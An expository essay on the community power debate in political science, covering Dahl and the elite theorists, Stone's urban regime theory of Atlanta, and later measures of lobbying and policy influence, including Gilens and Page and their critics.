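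Petras also objected to counting victories without considering what had happened before. Suppose a company has won for a hundred years and controls productive property worth $100 million. If a union then wins a five-cent raise, it has prevailed on that issue but has not become more powerful than the company.

One of Dahl's cases shows how political values entered the argument. A small businessman planned to put up metal houses for Black tenants in a white, largely Italian neighbourhood. The residents organised, won support from politicians and stopped him. Dahl presented this as an example of popular involvement in politics, while Petras saw white residents using local government to keep out people poorer than themselves. They agreed about who had won but disagreed about whether the outcome was democratic, which no record of the decision could settle. But Petras could fairly complain that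 Dahl had not asked what the prospective tenants wanted.

The pluralists' main charge against elite theorists was that no evidence could refute their theory. Dahl made this charge in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* and also guessed why people liked the idea of a hidden elite. He thought it made them feel like insiders and that its cynicism suited frustrated idealists.

Petras's paper shows that the charge was partly justified. He describes the city as obeying companies' commands when it tries to keep them from leaving, and suggests that schools and the mass media steer voters towards accepting the existing order. If concessions to business and popular support for the mayor both count as evidence of elite rule, it is hard to see what would count against it. Von der Muhll sees the same risk in claims about nondecisions, and suggests that the real disagreement was about how early in an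 issue's development researchers should start studying it.

Dahl's guess about motives is much weaker than his logical point. In Domhoff's account, Hunter and Mills were democrats who were disappointed to find powerful elites. That may fit Dahl's description of frustrated idealists, but it doesn't mean Hunter was wrong about who ran Atlanta.

### Pluralists give business a special place

Dahl's own position changed. He called his 1967 textbook *Pluralist Democracy in the United States* but renamed the second edition *Democracy in the United States: Promise and Performance*. Von der Muhll explains that Dahl wanted to escape the controversy over the word "pluralism" and stress the gap between democratic ideals and the government's record.

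A bigger change came in 1976, when Dahl and the economist Charles Lindblom wrote a new introduction to their 1953 book, *Politics, Economics and Welfare* (John Manley discusses the introduction in *Neo-Pluralism*, 1983). They wrote that business was not just another interest group, and that it was a serious mistake to describe American politics as a competition among such groups. Governments depend on companies to invest and employ people, but can only induce them to, not order them to. Officials therefore have reason to look after business even when no lobbyist asks them to. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom added that business normally keeps "grand issues", such as private enterprise itself and the distribution of wealth, off the political agenda. He concluded that the large private corporation does not fit democratic theory.

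This brought both men closer to critics such as Petras, Bachrach and Baratz. It also strengthened the objection that Dahl's scoring in New Haven had missed the influence of companies that could leave or stay away. But Dahl did not withdraw his findings about New Haven, and he was still disputing Domhoff's account of the city in 1979.

Manley called the older theory "pluralism I" and the revised one "pluralism II". He attributed the change to Vietnam, Watergate, persistent inflation and unemployment, and deepening inequality. He thought the new version contradicted itself. Dahl and Lindblom wanted major structural reform, but expected it to come in small steps through the institutions they considered defective. They wanted to redistribute wealth but had no clear standard for how much inequality was just. If business had a privileged position, it was also unclear how power could still be balanced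 among many groups.

The last objection is the most serious. Pluralists had never claimed that all groups were equal, but they needed to say how unequal groups could become before a system stopped being pluralist. Otherwise the term would fit any city with more than one organised group. The complaint about small steps is less convincing, since many small reforms can add up to a large change.

Manley preferred a class analysis, in which inequality is essential to capitalism and the state exists to protect private property. That analysis explains why inequality persisted, but Dahl's earlier question about evidence applies to it. Manley argued that owners can control a company indirectly even if managers run it. Testing that claim would require cases in which owners and managers wanted different things.

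### Why researchers moved on

Domhoff says that Hunter's findings seemed "dead and buried by the early 1970s". By 1980, the political scientist David Ricci was already treating the controversy as history in *Receiving ideas in political analysis*, which took the community power studies of 1950 to 1970 as its case. Researchers restudied Muncie and New Haven later in the 1970s, but the topic was no longer at the centre of political science.

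Researchers had reasons to leave the debate. The two sides had not agreed on a method, and Walton had shown that a study's results were associated with the method it used. Hundreds of publications had produced few firm generalisations about cities. These facts are well documented, but it is only an inference that they drove researchers away. Some carried on, and Domhoff complains in *The Shortcomings of Rival Urban Theories* that many pluralists were still arguing about method decades later.

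The effort that case studies required is another plausible reason for the decline. Dahl needed fifty long interviews and several years to study one city, while a researcher with government statistics could compare hundreds without fieldwork. But case studies took just as much effort in the 1960s, when they were multiplying, so effort can explain the decline only together with something that changed, such as better data or less confidence in what another case study would add.

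Political changes may also have made city governments seem less important. The events Manley listed were national. Petras had already argued that control was passing from towns to the federal government and national corporations, which would make local elites less worth identifying. But the riots and protests of the 1960s had given researchers new reasons to study cities.

Some scholars wanted to replace the question of who governs with theories of capitalism and the state. Manley ended his article by suggesting that class analysis replace the debate between pluralists and elite theorists. In 1976 the geographer David Harvey had described conflicts over living space as "mere reflections" of the tension between capital and labour. Anyone who accepted this had little reason to spend years finding out who won a dispute over a particular neighbourhood. These writings don't show how many researchers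 took up this alternative.

### Peterson's argument from competition

Paul Peterson's *City Limits* (1981) offered a different reason to care less about who governs. He argued that urban politics is mainly about land use, and that cities compete to improve their economic position. Residents and companies can move away, so a city has to attract and keep them to pay for public services. On this view, a small group may well lead development policy, but the city would pursue growth even without that group.

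Suppose a factory pays Alderford $500,000 a year in tax, and the council is thinking of adding $100,000. A neighbouring town offers to charge the factory the old amount. The council gains $100,000 if the factory stays and loses $500,000 if it leaves. If p is the probability that it leaves, the council breaks even when:

p × 500,000 = (1 − p) × 100,000

This gives p = 1/6. If the factory has more than a one-in-six chance of leaving, the council can expect to lose money by raising the tax, whether its members are shopkeepers or trade unionists.

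Peterson's argument is strong where companies can easily move and a city depends on them. It is weaker for downtown landowners, who can sell a site but cannot move it to another town. Competition between cities also does not determine which neighbourhood a city clears or who gets the land, which were the choices that mattered to the tenants of Oak Street.

Domhoff, a hostile critic of Peterson, disputes his belief that development politics was quiet and rational. He says residents often oppose growth projects and vote against bonds for stadiums and convention centres, and he quotes another political scientist who called Peterson's belief "the blooper of the decade". Domhoff thinks cities pursue growth because landowners and their allies organise to get it, while Peterson attributes it to competition between cities. Both explanations predict that most cities will favour development, so a better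 test would be a project that is likely to lose a city money but enrich nearby landowners. If officials regularly approve such projects, competition between cities is not enough to explain why.

Domhoff suggests that community power research more or less disappeared because of public-choice theory, which treats politicians as responding to voters much as businesses respond to customers. Peterson's book applied this theory to cities. But by Domhoff's own account, Hunter's findings had gone out of favour about ten years before the book appeared, so it cannot have started the decline, though it may have discouraged a revival.

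### Whether politics predicts the finding

The politics of the best-known researchers do not always match their findings about power. Hunter ran for Congress as a Progressive, which fits the idea that people on the left find elites. But in a 1953 book, eight years before Dahl published his pluralist account of New Haven, he and Lindblom wrote that they expected Americans to accept what they called the valid elements in socialist thought. According to Von der Muhll, C. Wright Mills gave that book one of its most favourable reviews.

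A proper test of whether researchers' politics influenced their findings would require recording the political views of many researchers before they began fieldwork and comparing those views with what they found in similar towns. A few famous people are too small a sample, and views published afterwards are poor evidence because a researcher who finds an elite may become more radical as a result.

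Politics could still affect a study through the choice of issues. Suppose Alderford has had eight major disputes, and business leaders won four of them. A researcher who studies three of the disputes can choose them in 56 ways. In four of these combinations business won every time, and in another four it lost every time. A researcher who chose after learning the results could therefore report that business always wins or that it never does. If the researcher chose at random, each of these results would have only a 7 per cent chance.

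Researchers can reduce this danger by choosing the issues, defining a victory and stating what result would count against their theory before they know who won. They could also let an opponent of the theory choose half the issues. These steps would not reveal demands that never became disputes, so researchers would need to ask residents about those separately. The steps also would not prevent disagreements like the one over the metal houses, where both sides accepted the facts.

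Researchers can also give their opponents the raw evidence, as Dahl did when he shared his New Haven interviews with Domhoff.

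## Atlanta from 1946 to 1988: from who rules to who can get things done

Hunter had asked Atlantans who was powerful but had said little about what their city government did. In the 1970s the political scientist Clarence Stone tried to fill that gap, with the dispute between Hunter and Dahl in mind. He studied Atlanta's urban renewal programme from 1950 to 1970 and published the results in 1976 as *Economic Growth and Neighborhood Discontent*.

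### What business and the neighbourhoods got

Domhoff summarises the book in detail, though he favours a rival to the theory Stone later developed. Downtown business leaders wanted to expand the central business district into poor Black neighbourhoods, which were also growing. They worked through the Central Atlanta Improvement Association, whose members sat on the city's housing authority and on a citizens' committee that business and government jointly funded. They also had informal contacts with the mayor, a former downtown businessman. Unlike Lee in New Haven, the mayor left the programme to others to avoid becoming a target of controversy.

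Residents objected almost at once. In 1950 people in a white neighbourhood protested against a tentative plan, and a Black newspaper warned that renewal could become "Negro removal". Stone therefore had open conflicts to study, which Dahl had mostly lacked.

Between 1954 and 1962 the downtown coalition achieved nearly all its main aims. It had agreed to sites for low-income housing in return for Black leaders' support, but a middle-income white neighbourhood blocked them. This defeat did business leaders little harm, but it left displaced Black residents struggling to find homes. Between 1962 and 1969, despite many more protests, business leaders obtained land for a stadium, a civic centre and a university's expansion. They also quietly blocked neighbourhoods' repeated requests for public housing.

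These results come close to meeting Dahl's test for a ruling elite. The downtown group was fairly well defined, other groups openly wanted something different, and the downtown group regularly won. But Stone studied only one policy field, and business leaders had more at stake in it than in most others.

The timing of a study could have changed its result. In early 1966 a neighbourhood group saved half of its area from clearance. Disorder broke out in two other Black neighbourhoods in September, and in November the mayor announced a goal of 17,000 homes for people with low and moderate incomes, 9,800 of them within two years. A researcher who ended the study then would have recorded a major victory for the neighbourhoods. But officials stalled as the protests died down, neighbourhood groups began to argue among themselves, and only a few thousand of the homes were built.

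Officials blamed neighbourhood opposition for stalling low-income housing. Stone thought the lack of business support mattered more, because business leaders had made it clear that they wanted such housing outside the city. If building also stalled on sites that no neighbourhood opposed, Stone was probably right.

Dahl argued that citizens have unused political resources that they can draw on when they feel threatened. Between 1956 and 1966, expressways, urban renewal and downtown building forced one in seven Atlantans out of their homes. Many residents organised, but they could not make officials keep their promises after the protests ended.

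### Two mayors and one coalition

In *Regime Politics* (1989), Stone extended the story to cover 1946 to 1988. He wanted to know why politicians who depended on different voters governed with much the same partners. He again reconstructed many major decisions, but he also traced relationships from one decision to the next, looking for partners who kept working together even when the issue, the mayor and the racial make-up of the city changed. Dahl, by contrast, had scored each issue area separately and then checked which names recurred.

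The partners he found were the white business elite and the Black middle class. Stone (2015) explains in *Now and Then* that their alliance became possible when federal courts abolished the "white primary", which had excluded Black voters from the South's most important elections. Atlanta's corporate leaders, especially Robert Woodruff of Coca-Cola, cared how the city looked to outsiders. Black leaders could negotiate with them, but not with the rural politicians who dominated Georgia. Wang (2018) notes in *The Extent of Policy Integration and the Formation of Urban Regimes* that the coalition combined downtown rebuilding with the hiring of Black teachers and police officers and an end to segregation in public places.

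In 1973 Atlanta elected its first Black mayor, Maynard Jackson. According to Pierre's review of Stone's book (*Clarence N. Stone*, 1991), Jackson had mobilised poorer residents, and he encouraged neighbourhoods to take part in planning. He also challenged the downtown business elite, which made him more popular with voters but risked driving away investors. Stone concluded that Jackson's plans failed largely because the business elite and the white middle class tacitly opposed them. Jackson's successor, Andrew Young, repaired relations with business. Young said that money, not politics, controls the world, and that his role was to get white residents "some of the power" and Black residents "some of the money".

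Stone regarded all this as a single regime because its central members and its basic way of securing cooperation had stayed the same. He added that the influence of its Black partners had "expanded enormously". Domhoff concludes more simply from the book that the election of Black officials had little or no impact on the growth coalition. This fairly describes the city's development policy, but it leaves out the jobs and social standing that the Black middle class gained. As Pierre reports, the benefits of growth did not trickle down to poor Black residents.

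Whether Atlanta had one regime or two depends partly on how "regime" is defined. If a coalition still counts as the same regime after a large shift in the balance of power among its members, its stability is less surprising than it sounds.

### Why winning an election is not enough

*Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern* (Stone, 1993) sets out the general theory. Like Dahl and Lindblom in 1976, Stone starts from the fact that officials cannot order companies to invest, even though a city can take land for public purposes, change zoning rules and raise taxes. Officials who only want to provide routine services need to do little more than win occasional elections, but those who want to rebuild a district need partners with money, expertise and organisation.

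Officials therefore look for groups that have these resources and want something the city can provide. Partners will gradually leave a coalition that fails to deliver, so its resources have to match its main aims. Once people have worked together successfully, their next project is easier, which gives them a reason to protect the relationship even when they disagree. Large projects also produce what Stone calls "small opportunities", such as contracts, jobs and new schools, which the coalition can use to reward supporters and divide opponents.

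Stone's most original claim is that people adjust their aims to what seems achievable. In New Haven, federal grants encouraged city hall and business to work together, and no comparable money encouraged other alliances. On this view, Lee wanted to rebuild downtown partly because a few well-placed people could get it done, and he was neither imposing his will on business leaders nor carrying out their orders.

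Stone also used the theory to answer Polsby, who presumed that a banker would spend his time at the bank, not manipulating community decisions. Stone argued that a downtown bank has loans and property all over the city, so transport, taxes, policing and schools affect its business.

He distinguished four types of regime by how much their aims require:

| Type of regime | Main aim | What it requires | Examples |
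|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Routine services and low taxes | Occasional approval from voters | More common in the past |
| Development | Changes in land use that promote growth | Cooperation among a few leaders of institutions, and public money | New Haven under Lee |
| Middle-class progressive | Affordable housing, environmental protection and controls on developers | The same resources, plus active and informed citizens | San Francisco |
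| Lower-class opportunity expansion | Better education, training and access to jobs and ownership | Large-scale mobilisation of poorer residents | Mostly hypothetical, with hints in Baltimore and in Chicago under Harold Washington |

A development regime needs little from the public except that voters don't remove the coalition from office, but it can still fail. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, small property owners worried about taxes used a referendum to stop the city's redevelopment programme.

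### Power to, power over and preemptive power

Stone's encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies* distinguishes two forms of power. "Power over" is one actor's ability to dominate another, which is close to Dahl's definition of power. "Power to" is people's ability to do together what none of them could do alone. A mayor, a bank and a federal agency may together have the power to rebuild a street even if none can command the others.

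A coalition that can already govern has an advantage over any group that wants to replace it, which Stone calls preemptive power. Challengers must first assemble enough resources of their own, while the coalition can share benefits with groups that join it and withhold them from those that don't. Jackson, for example, had the mayor's office and the votes, but his supporters in the neighbourhoods could not replace the investment that business leaders controlled. According to Pierre, elected officials in Atlanta never had a viable alternative to the business elite as a partner. Business leaders could obstruct Jackson's plans by withholding their cooperation, without having to defeat him at the polls.

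Suppose the mayor of Alderford has time for only one large programme. She values building homes for farm tenants at 100 points and rebuilding the high street at 60. The County Bank is willing to help with the high street but has no interest in the homes.

| Programme | Value to the mayor | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes without the bank | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| High street with the bank | 60 | 0.8 | 48 |
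| Homes with the bank (not on offer) | 100 | 0.7 | 70 |

The mayor proposes the high street, and the council approves it unanimously. Under Dahl's scoring rule, she gets one success and the bank gets none, because there was no dispute for it to win. Yet she would have chosen the homes if the bank had been equally willing to help with them. The bank did not even need to keep housing off the agenda, since the mayor could work out that the homes would probably fail.

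None of the three methods would reveal this on its own. A list of directors shows that the bank has resources, but not that the mayor needed them. Informants might say that the bank is powerful without being able to name anything it has done. The decisional record would be the same if the mayor had preferred the high street, so a researcher cannot infer hidden power from the absence of conflict.

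The researcher could ask the mayor and her staff which programmes they considered and why they dropped them. A better test would come if a state grant later made the homes affordable without the bank. If the mayor then switched to them, the bank's money had probably shaped her earlier choice. Such changes may take years, which is a good reason to study a city for four decades. *Community Power Studies* similarly suggests that this kind of power is hard to observe except in "a long flow of events" and in what might have happened instead.

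### Landowners as the driving force

Stone's theory leaves open who a city's main partners will be. The sociologist Harvey Molotch had given a definite answer in 1976, which he and John Logan developed in *Urban Fortunes* (1987). They argued that landowners organise the growth coalition to raise the value of their land. Domhoff, who supports this theory, explains that landowners care about a place's "exchange value", the rent or sale price it can bring, while residents care about its "use value" as somewhere to live, with their neighbours and familiar streets. The theory therefore predicts repeated conflict between growth coalitions and neighbourhoods.

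The two theories mostly identify the same people in post-war Atlanta, but they differ over why these people work together. Domhoff objects to Stone's idea that preferences are fluid, because landowners cannot treat rents and profits as optional and many residents are deeply attached to their homes. He is right that some aims hardly change. But Stone had said that "fluid" meant open to change, not volatile, and a landowner can want higher rents all his life while changing his mind about what will produce them. Atlanta's business leaders seem to have changed their minds in this way when they accepted desegregation for the sake of the city's growth and reputation.

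Better evidence would come from a city where officials gained a large new source of money unconnected to land values, such as a foundation that paid for schools. The case would support Stone if the officials then changed both their partners and their priorities, and Molotch if landowners still dominated the agenda. Researchers could also look for disputes between landowners and other large businesses, for example over a tax on employers to pay for a stadium. If officials regularly sided with the landowners even when the employers had more to offer the city, that would be hard to explain with Stone's theory.

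Domhoff thinks San Francisco counts against Stone's theory. Opponents of freeways and high-rise buildings there used lawsuits, demonstrations and ballot initiatives until developers made concessions, including affordable housing, and the two sides began to cooperate only after that. This is good evidence against Stone's later warning that simple resistance can leave a group isolated. But it doesn't refute the whole theory, because Stone had already written that progressive regimes depend partly on coercion, and had used San Francisco's referendums as an example.

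Domhoff also cites research by Morcol, Zimmermann and Stich on a regional transport authority that Atlanta's growth coalition helped to create. They concluded that the case supported Molotch's theory more than Stone's. This is limited evidence for preferring Molotch's theory, because it is a single case and the two theories are especially hard to tell apart in Atlanta.

### Cooperation between unequal partners

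Domhoff's more serious complaint is that talk of "power to" can hide domination, since tenants who lose their homes to a stadium are not taking part in a cooperative project. He quotes Altschuler and Luberoff, who compared theories of city politics and found that in Stone's own account of Atlanta "the business partners are clearly dominant".

Stone partly accepts this. *Community Power Studies* acknowledges that when some groups combine to pursue their own priorities, those left out may experience the result as domination. But this still gives researchers no way to measure how unequal the members of a coalition are. They could ask what each partner would lose by leaving. Atlanta's business leaders could wait for another mayor, but Jackson had only a few years to show results, which suggests that he was the more dependent partner.

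It is also unclear who belongs to a governing coalition. Pierre points out that if the coalition is everyone with political power, anyone with a say is a member by definition. Researchers would do better to identify the members from their meetings, money and joint projects before looking at who got what they wanted.

### A term that spread too far

In *Urban Regime Theory*, James Smith describes how researchers in the 1990s and 2000s found regimes in one city after another. Some used the word for any group of people who worked together, including short-term alliances around a single project, although Stone had meant a stable arrangement that develops over a long time. In *The evolution of urban regime theory* (2001), Mossberger and Stoker warned that stretching the concept this way could make it meaningless. They tried to restore its core components and argued that it had helped to reorient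 the American debate about power. Wang complains that researchers kept proposing new types of regime without a theory of why a city would have one type instead of another.

The theory also depends on American conditions. According to Smith, Jonathan Davies found in 2003 that Britain's urban partnerships were not regimes in Stone's sense, because public bodies kept the authority to make decisions and business played a mainly symbolic role. This criticism applies more to researchers who applied the theory in other countries than to Stone, who wrote in his 1993 article that he had not designed his four types for comparisons between countries.

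McGovern (2019), in *Analyzing Urban Politics*, reports another criticism, that regime theory gives race a secondary role because it concentrates on politics and the economy. Although race is central to Stone's history of Atlanta, his theory explains why a group with few resources has little influence, and explains much less about why Black residents had so few resources to begin with.

### A looser governing circle

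Stone had set out to explain why Atlanta's arrangements lasted, so his theory was understandably weaker on how they might end. Smith describes several changes that undermined the old regimes. The federal government withdrew much of the money that had brought mayors and business leaders together. States created their own development bodies, such as the Maryland Stadium Authority, which led major projects in Baltimore. Local banks and companies became branches of global ones, whose managers had less reason to care about any particular city.

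Rast (2015), in *Urban Regime Theory and the Problem of Change*, notes that Stone himself had turned his attention from stability to change. Stone (2015), in *Reflections on Regime Politics From Governing Coalition to Urban Political Order*, proposes replacing the regime with the broader idea of a political order that has several tiers. Researchers using this approach compare periods in a city's history and ask how forces inside and outside the city combined in each. They can more easily include courts, federal policy and social movements, but a theory that allows for so many influences is harder to disprove than the claim that a city needs business partners to carry out large projects.

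Atlanta illustrates why Stone changed his approach. In *Now and Then*, he recalls that Rich's department store once drove development in lower downtown and helped create MARTA, the city's transit system. By 2015 Georgia State University was the main developer in that area. The Atlanta Opera had moved to suburban Cobb County, which has no MARTA connection, and the Braves baseball team was about to follow. Downtown landowners would probably have fought such moves if they were still running the city, but Stone saw signs that the business elite had lost interest in the centre.

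The coalition's weakening had not given poor residents more influence. Stone thought they had become more scattered and marginalised because the public housing projects, once key places for registering Black voters, were all or nearly all gone. He could not fully explain why Atlanta had seen no surge in progressive politics like those in Pittsburgh, Phoenix and Seattle, but he suggested that Atlantans might still be attached to an alliance that had worked well for many of them.

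## National and European policy: later tests of reputation and outcomes

Researchers who study lobbying in Washington or Brussels face much the same problem as Hunter and Dahl faced in American cities. They can find out who met officials and what the government decided, but not what it would have decided without those meetings. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes three approaches: process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment. He treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, which is close to Dahl's definition of power.

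### Three measures of lobbying

Process tracing is the modern counterpart of the decisional method. The researcher follows a policy step by step, recording what each group wanted, whom it approached, how officials responded and whether the outcome matched the group's aims. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. She pointed to the group's access to decision-makers, the timing of its activities and how its ideas reappeared in official decisions.

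Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because private lobbying leaves gaps in the evidence and a strict researcher may take a gap as proof that nothing happened. Researchers also have no agreed standard for what counts as a lot of influence. One case study examined an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The EU did not create the fund, but the study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. But success alone doesn't show influence, since governments may have had their own reasons for rejecting the fund.

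Attributed influence is a survey version of the reputational method. Researchers ask groups to rate their own influence or one another's, or they ask expert observers. Respondents can take every kind of influence into account, including a company's unspoken power to invest elsewhere, but they may have reasons to mislead. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) complained that business had far more influence than they did, while business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs. Experts have less at stake, but they may repeat what they have read in academic studies.

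Preference attainment has no exact counterpart in the older debate. The researcher compares the outcome with what each actor wanted, whether or not the actor did anything visible. This resembles Domhoff's "who wins?", but a company can score well without attending a meeting or proposing a policy. In a study of 15 European legislative proposals, Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz measured a group's influence on its national government as:

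influence = |group's aim − ministry's first position| − |group's aim − final national position|

Suppose a group wants a pollution limit of 20, and the ministry first proposes 60 but settles on 45. The gap shrinks from 40 to 25, so the group scores 15. But if the ministry had expected opposition and proposed 20 from the start, the group would score zero. Dür suggests that such anticipation may help explain why nobody contested the ministry's position on many of the issues. Mayor Lee's dealings with the Citizens Action Commission raised the same difficulty.

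The choice of which proposals to study can also hide influence. A researcher who samples from the European Commission's published proposals will miss any that lobbyists stopped before publication, which earlier studies of power called nondecisions.

Dür recommends combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. The two errors may differ in size, so treating the results as a low and a high estimate is safer than averaging them. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, measure preference attainment, self-rated influence and reputational influence among 312 organisations and other participants in Swiss energy policy. This design lets a researcher check whether money appears to buy influence on all three measures or only on one.

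### What predicts a reputation for influence

Hunter's critics suspected that his informants were responding to wealth or publicity, but neither side could say what earned a person nominations. Policy network researchers have since tested this by asking the organisations involved in a policy which of the others are influential. They treat each answer as a link from one organisation to another, then use a statistical model to estimate what makes a link more likely, such as formal authority or existing cooperation between the two.

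Fischer and Sciarini (2015), in *Unpacking reputational power*, examined ten decision-making processes in Switzerland and separated the factors that a measure of power should reflect from those it should not. The results were reassuring overall, but informants systematically attributed more power to organisations they worked with.

Fischer and Sciarini see this as a sign of self-promotion or misperception. An organisation that calls its partners powerful makes itself look important, and it also sees more of what they do. Alternatively, organisations may choose powerful partners in the first place, in which case some of the extra nominations are accurate. Researchers could check by comparing the ratings an organisation receives from its partners with those from its opponents. The bias matters for Hunter's study because the leaders he interviewed belonged to the same clubs and rated one another.

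Ingold and Leifeld (2016), in *Structural and Institutional Determinants of Influence Reputation*, found that actors' formal roles and their positions in the network both helped explain their reputation for influence. *Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics*, a study of climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and Sweden, found that organisations' ties and institutional roles predicted their reputation for influence better than their advocacy tactics did.

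So the positional method remains useful partly because it helps explain the results of the reputational one. These findings help answer the complaint that reputation merely reflects publicity, since campaigning counted for less than office and contacts. But they do not show that the reputations are correct, since informants may infer influence from formal positions, as Grabino did in New Haven.

### Getting one's way and causing the outcome

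Preference attainment raises a different problem, because an actor can be close to the outcome without having affected it. In a variant called paired comparisons, the researcher takes two actors at a time and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the final decision. Suppose a government would have set a pollution limit of 80 if nobody had lobbied, but an environmental group that wanted 0 persuaded it to choose 50. A manufacturer that wanted 60 did nothing, yet it gets the point because it is only 10 away from the result, while the environmental group is 50 away.

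The method's inventors try to correct for this in a second step by asking whether the actor's own influence produced the result, which requires judging what would otherwise have happened. Dür thinks the bias against extreme aims may explain why the inventors rated the United States as much less influential than the EU and Japan in their analysis of the 1992 climate convention.

An actor that gets exactly what it wants may have had no influence. The table lists three possibilities for an actor that wins.

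| Why the actor got what it wanted | Likely outcome if it had wanted the opposite | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Its own influence | A different decision | Officials changed their plans because of the actor's views or expected reaction |
| A stronger actor wanted the same thing | The same decision | Cases in which the two actors disagreed |
| Luck | The same decision | An unrelated cause, such as a court ruling or a budget shortfall |

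A count of wins would be the same in all three cases. The political scientist Martin Gilens similarly distinguishes a group's influence over policy from the agreement between policy and its wishes in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015). In "democracy by coincidence", ordinary people get many of the policies they want, but only because more influential people want the same policies.

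### Gilens and Page's 1,779 policy questions

In a 2014 article, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate the influence of middle-income and affluent Americans on federal policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, Gilens estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He and his assistants then checked whether the government had adopted the change within four years.

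They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and industries. Their index compared the number in favour with the number against on a logarithmic scale, so an eleventh supporter added less than a second. The data include some proposals that policymakers had never seriously considered and that a study of formal decisions would miss.

Bashir (2015), a critic of the article, reprints its main coefficients. They measure how strongly each group's preferences predicted a change in policy, first separately and then with the other two groups' preferences held constant.

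| Whose preferences | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's analysis, average citizens seemed to matter when tested alone, but their coefficient fell almost to zero when all the groups were in the same model. With the other groups neutral, the estimated chance that a policy would be adopted rose from about 18 to 45 per cent as support among the affluent went from 20 to 80 per cent. It stayed near 30 per cent whatever average citizens wanted. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, while affluent citizens and organised business had a good deal.

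Business groups together had nearly twice as much influence as mass-membership groups, mainly because more of them took part. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group.

The three predictors together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so it would be wrong to say that any of these groups dominated policy. The affluent were also not an economic elite in Hunter's or Domhoff's sense. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, puts the 90th percentile at a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens and Page argued that the truly wealthy probably had even more influence, but their data did not separately measure what that group wanted.

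### When the middle and the affluent disagree

The main difficulty is that average and affluent citizens usually want the same things. Across the 1,779 questions, their levels of support correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors that the two measures shared. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 questions, about 90 per cent. They therefore looked only at the other 185, which satisfy Dahl's requirement that preferences conflict.

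| Which majority favoured the change | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent only | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| The middle only | 78 | 20 | 58 |

The affluent won 98 of their 185 disagreements with the middle, getting 40 changes they wanted and avoiding 58 they opposed. The middle won the other 87, or 47 per cent, a percentage Bashir reached independently. These counts contradict Gilens and Page's earlier claim that when most citizens disagree with economic elites "they generally lose", at least for the affluent people in the data.

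But an almost even split does not show that the two groups had equal influence. The middle opposed change more often than the affluent did, and American institutions make change difficult. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted the same 32 per cent of proposals whoever favoured them, the affluent would have won about 87 times, 11 fewer than they did. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent wanted and 26 per cent of those that only the middle wanted. Branham and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant.

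The affluent sometimes used their advantage to move policy to the left, winning several liberal changes that middle-income people opposed, including access to the abortion pill RU-486. Middle-income people never won a conservative change that the affluent opposed.

The dataset also contains fewer independent tests of who has power than it counts. According to Bashir, at least nine of the survey questions concerned the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the dataset records each one as a separate victory for the affluent.

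Bashir also challenged the near-zero coefficient for average citizens. He generated artificial data in which their true coefficient was about 0.4, and found that Gilens and Page's method gave an estimate near zero in more than 20 per cent of trials. Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir had kept only about 5 per cent of the artificial datasets, and that these showed unusually weak links between average citizens and policy. Bashir had also shrunk the coefficients by converting the outcome to yes or no. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1 per cent of trials gave an estimate near zero.

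The reply seriously weakens Bashir's simulation but does not fully answer it, because the real outcomes were also yes or no, while those in Gilens's rerun were not. The reply also does not address the count of disagreements.

### A statistical paradox in the data

Gilens had earlier dealt with the similarity of income groups' preferences by analysing only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns argues that this seemingly sensible step misled researchers for two decades because of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses in the combined data.

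The following invented figures show how it works. Each row represents the same number of proposals.

| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each kind of proposal, 20 points more support from the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. In the combined data, however, the government adopts 35 per cent of proposals whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support them, so the poor seem to have no influence. The government could be responding equally to the poor and the affluent while something else, such as business lobbying, helps the proposals that the affluent like more.

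But the table would show exactly the same figures if the government listened only to the affluent. Adoption would rise from 25 to 35 to 45 per cent as their support rose from 30 to 50 to 70 per cent, and the opinions of the poor would make no difference.

Enns found this ambiguity in the real data. On the 723 proposals with a large gap between the preferences of the poor (the 10th income percentile) and the affluent, Gilens's method gave coefficients of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. After Enns adjusted for the higher adoption rate of proposals that the affluent liked more, the coefficients were 0.33 and 0.31. He then simulated equal influence for both groups, and Gilens's method wrongly showed no influence for the poor. But when he simulated a government that responded to only one group, his corrected analysis wrongly showed influence for both.

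Enns concludes that nobody can tell from these data which income group the government follows. He does not claim that poor or average citizens have as much influence as the affluent. He extends the criticism to Gilens and Page's joint model, because its results depend heavily on how much shared measurement error the researcher assumes. When he treated the public as a single group, public opinion and interest groups predicted policy to a similar extent.

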